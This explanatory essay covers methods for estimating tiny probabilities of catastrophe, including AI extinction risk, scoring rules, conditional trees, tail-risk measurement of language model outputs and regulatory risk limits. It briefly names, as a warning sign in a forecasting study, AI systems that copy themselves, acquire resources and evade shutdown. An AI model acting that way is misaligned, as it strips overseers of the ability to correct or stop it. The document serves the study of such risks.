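A logarithmic scale gives every factor of ten the same space. If the line runs from certainty to one in a billion, 0.1% is a third of the way along, and a person can easily mark the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Phaedra Corso and colleagues found that such a scale also made the amount people would pay for safer cars more sensitive to the size of the risk reduction. But a logarithmic scale could bias the answers of people who have no idea and choose the middle, which is about 1 in 30,000 on this line and 50% on a percentage line.

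Ranking risks can expose such a bias. If a forecaster accepts Toby Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for a supervolcano and thinks AI is more dangerous, she can't consistently put the risk from AI at 1 in 30 million. The ranking doesn't determine how far above 1 in 10,000 her estimate should be.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes reversing the question, so that the researcher names a probability and the forecaster says what outcome has that chance. She might answer that there is a 1% chance of more than 100,000 deaths from a particular cause and a 0.1% chance of more than 20 million. She doesn't type a small number, so she can't round it to zero, but she still needs to know what a 0.1% chance means.

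Karger and colleagues therefore also propose that forecasters practice with probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds, including stable systems and ones in which a small change can grow out of control. Forecasters would learn to check their answers for contradictions, such as giving war a lower chance in the next three years than in the first of those years. It is unclear whether this practice would improve real forecasts. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a century of research has shown that people find it hard to transfer skills from one subject to another.

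### Scoring small forecasts

Forecasters also need an incentive to distinguish a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance. The Brier score provides almost none, so Karger and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster loses 4.6 points if an event she gave a 1% chance occurs, and 6.9 points if she gave it a 0.1% chance. If she gave it zero, her loss is infinite, so later forecasts can't make up for it.

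The table compares the average extra penalty for several errors under the two rules, using the usual Brier score from 0 to 1.

| True chance | Forecast | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.000001 | Infinite |

Under the logarithmic score, the expected penalty for reporting a 0.1% chance as 1% is about a third of the penalty for saying that a fair coin has a 60% chance of landing heads.

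This rule could cause overestimation if researchers accept only whole percentages. Someone who believes the chance is 1 in 10,000 would avoid zero and type 1%, which is 100 times the chance they believe in. The rule also doesn't provide any missing evidence about rare events. If none of the rare events in a tournament occurs, a person who answered zero every time gets a perfect score.

For questions that nobody can settle for decades, Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring. They would randomly assign skilled forecasters to two teams and score each team on how well it predicts the other's median answer. The forecasters would get feedback within days instead of in 2100. But the teams could agree closely and both be wrong. For example, if entering answers in a percentage box inflated everyone's estimates, both teams would predict the inflated answers.

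Karger and colleagues want forecasters to report what they believe and policymakers to decide how much caution the stakes justify. They oppose scoring rules that punish underestimates of extinction risk more than overestimates, which some people favor because missing a real danger would be worse. If officials ignore any risk below 1%, researchers should teach them why a smaller chance of a billion deaths matters rather than raise the forecast to 1%.

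### Estimating a risk in steps

People may find a rare disaster easier to judge if they break it into a series of less unlikely steps. The probability that events A, B and C all happen is

P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

*Judging Unlikely Conjunctions* gives the example of a nuclear plant where a faulty valve goes undetected, an emergency requires it, and the backup is out of service. If each event has a 1 in 100 chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in a million. But if poor maintenance makes the backup unavailable in 1 in 10 of the cases where the main valve is faulty, the chance rises to 1 in 100,000.

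Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make an estimate much too low. Suppose a forecaster lists six things that must happen before AI causes extinction and gives each a 50% chance. Her estimate is 1.6%. If she splits each step in two and again gives every step 50%, the estimate falls to 0.02%, though she has learned nothing new about AI. If the earlier steps make the later ones likely, she should perhaps give each of the original six an 80% chance, which would raise the estimate to 26%.

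A single chain of steps also omits disasters that happen in other ways. The conditional trees that Karger and colleagues recommend include branches for what happens if a step fails, and the forecaster adds up the risk from every branch. She can also estimate the total directly before she looks at the tree. If the two estimates differ greatly, she needs to think again, though the difference doesn't show which is better.

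In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether trees help people find useful warning signs. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds about the risk of human extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their own estimate of that risk. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites.

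An event is informative in this sense only if it is reasonably likely and would change the forecaster's mind. In the project with 22 people, the sceptics gave a 1% chance that an independent evaluator would find AI systems able to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown by 2030. Such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. For their current estimate to be consistent, they should lower it to about 0.09% if there is no such finding, since

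0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% ≈ 0.1%.

The sceptics don't expect to learn much from this question, but they have said in advance which finding would make them ten times as worried. Someone who had rounded the risk to zero would have no reason to watch for that finding. However, even the best question about the near future would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap between the groups.

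McCaslin and colleagues used only eight forecasters, who answered difficult questions quickly. The researchers did not test whether breaking a risk into steps makes the final estimate more accurate, so we don't know how often multiplying the probabilities of the steps produces an estimate that is too low.

### Measuring rare failures of language models

Researchers can measure some rare AI failures instead of asking people to guess. If a language model gives a harmful answer to one in a million queries, the expected number in a billion queries is

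1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000.

If a model gives a harmful answer to one in a million queries on average, a test with 1,000 queries would have a 99.9% chance of missing the problem. A test with a million queries would still have a 37% chance of missing it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk of harmful answers across more queries than they tested. They measure the chance that each test query produces a particular harmful answer, even if the model usually refuses. They then look at how this chance rises among the most dangerous queries and extend the trend to larger numbers of queries.

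Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The negative logarithms of these chances are 9.21 and 6.91, so the second is three quarters of the first. The method assumes that the same ratio holds for each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. It predicts a chance of about 0.6% for the most dangerous query in 10,000 and about 2% for the most dangerous in 100,000.

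Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the most dangerous query among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Such forecasts are useful for finding problems before release, but they never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. Jones and colleagues also assumed that users would ask the same kinds of questions as the testers, but someone trying to misuse a model can change tactics.

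In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions and found that checking a single answer to each question often misses the risk. One version of Meta's Llama gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when asked each one once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each.

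Drawing that many answers takes a lot of computation, so the researchers alter the model to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the change. If the altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each is 2,000 times less likely to come from the original, the original's rate is 0.20 / 2,000, or 1 in 10,000. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers. However, even innocent rewording of a question could change the risk by several orders of magnitude.

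Neither method can measure the chance of human extinction. Both need a failure that researchers can recognize in a model's output, and many queries similar to those the model will receive later. Harmful answers don't always lead to catastrophe, because the damage also depends on who reads them, what those readers can do and whether anyone stops them. Tests on today's queries don't show how a more capable model would behave. A measured failure rate can provide the probability of one step in a conditional tree, but forecasters still have to judge the others.

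### Checking whether the decision changes

The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI was 0.38%, and the experts' was 3%. A government can first check whether it would make the same decision at either number. If it would, it may not need to know which is closer to the truth.

Suppose a program would remove one hundredth of the risk to 340 million Americans, and the government values each life at $10 million. The program is worth its cost if the risk is higher than

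cost / (0.01 × 340 million × $10 million).

If the program costs $10 billion, the break-even risk is about 0.03%. Both estimates, 0.38% and 3%, are above that, so the program passes without settling the dispute. At $200 billion, the break-even risk is about 0.6%, and the program passes at 3% but fails at 0.38%. More work on the estimate could then be worthwhile.

This check shows when rounding or inflating the risk would change the choice. It works only if the range includes the true risk, and 0.38% to 3% may be too narrow. The government should also vary the one hundredth, which is probably as uncertain as the risk.

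Karger and colleagues propose judging policies by how many percentage points they remove from a risk. Halving a 1 in 1,000 risk removes 0.05 points, while halving a 1 in 100,000 risk removes only 0.0005. If a government has $100 million to spend and can adopt only one policy, it should choose one that costs $100 million and removes two points over one that costs $1 million and removes one point, even though the cheaper policy achieves more per dollar.

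### Numerical risk limits

Some regulators set a limit on the probability of an accident. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep severe damage to a reactor's core to less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The usual standard for airliners is that any failure that could cause a catastrophe should occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

Regulators derived the aviation figure from a target of no more than one catastrophic accident from system failures in 10 million flight hours. They assumed about 100 possible causes and divided the total equally among them, which limited each to one accident in a billion flight hours. This prevents designers from dismissing many small risks one at a time.

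Engineers can test parts and combine their failure rates, but even these calculations can miss events that disable several safety systems at once, as one tsunami did at Fukushima. At least five commercial reactors, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have suffered core damage in roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. This record shows that meeting a target on paper is not enough, though it doesn't refute the US target, because the reactors had different designs and operated under different rules.

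In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed risk limits for AI. They recommended using these limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are not yet reliable enough to determine decisions on their own. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon, which developers can test more easily than they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

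If a regulator limited the chance of extinction by 2100 to one in a million, both the superforecasters' estimate and the experts' would breach the limit, by factors of 3,800 and 30,000. The graduates' estimate of 1 in 30 million would meet it, so the regulator would still have to decide whose estimate to use. A developer who claimed to meet the limit would need an argument with much less than a one-in-a-million chance of containing a fatal mistake.
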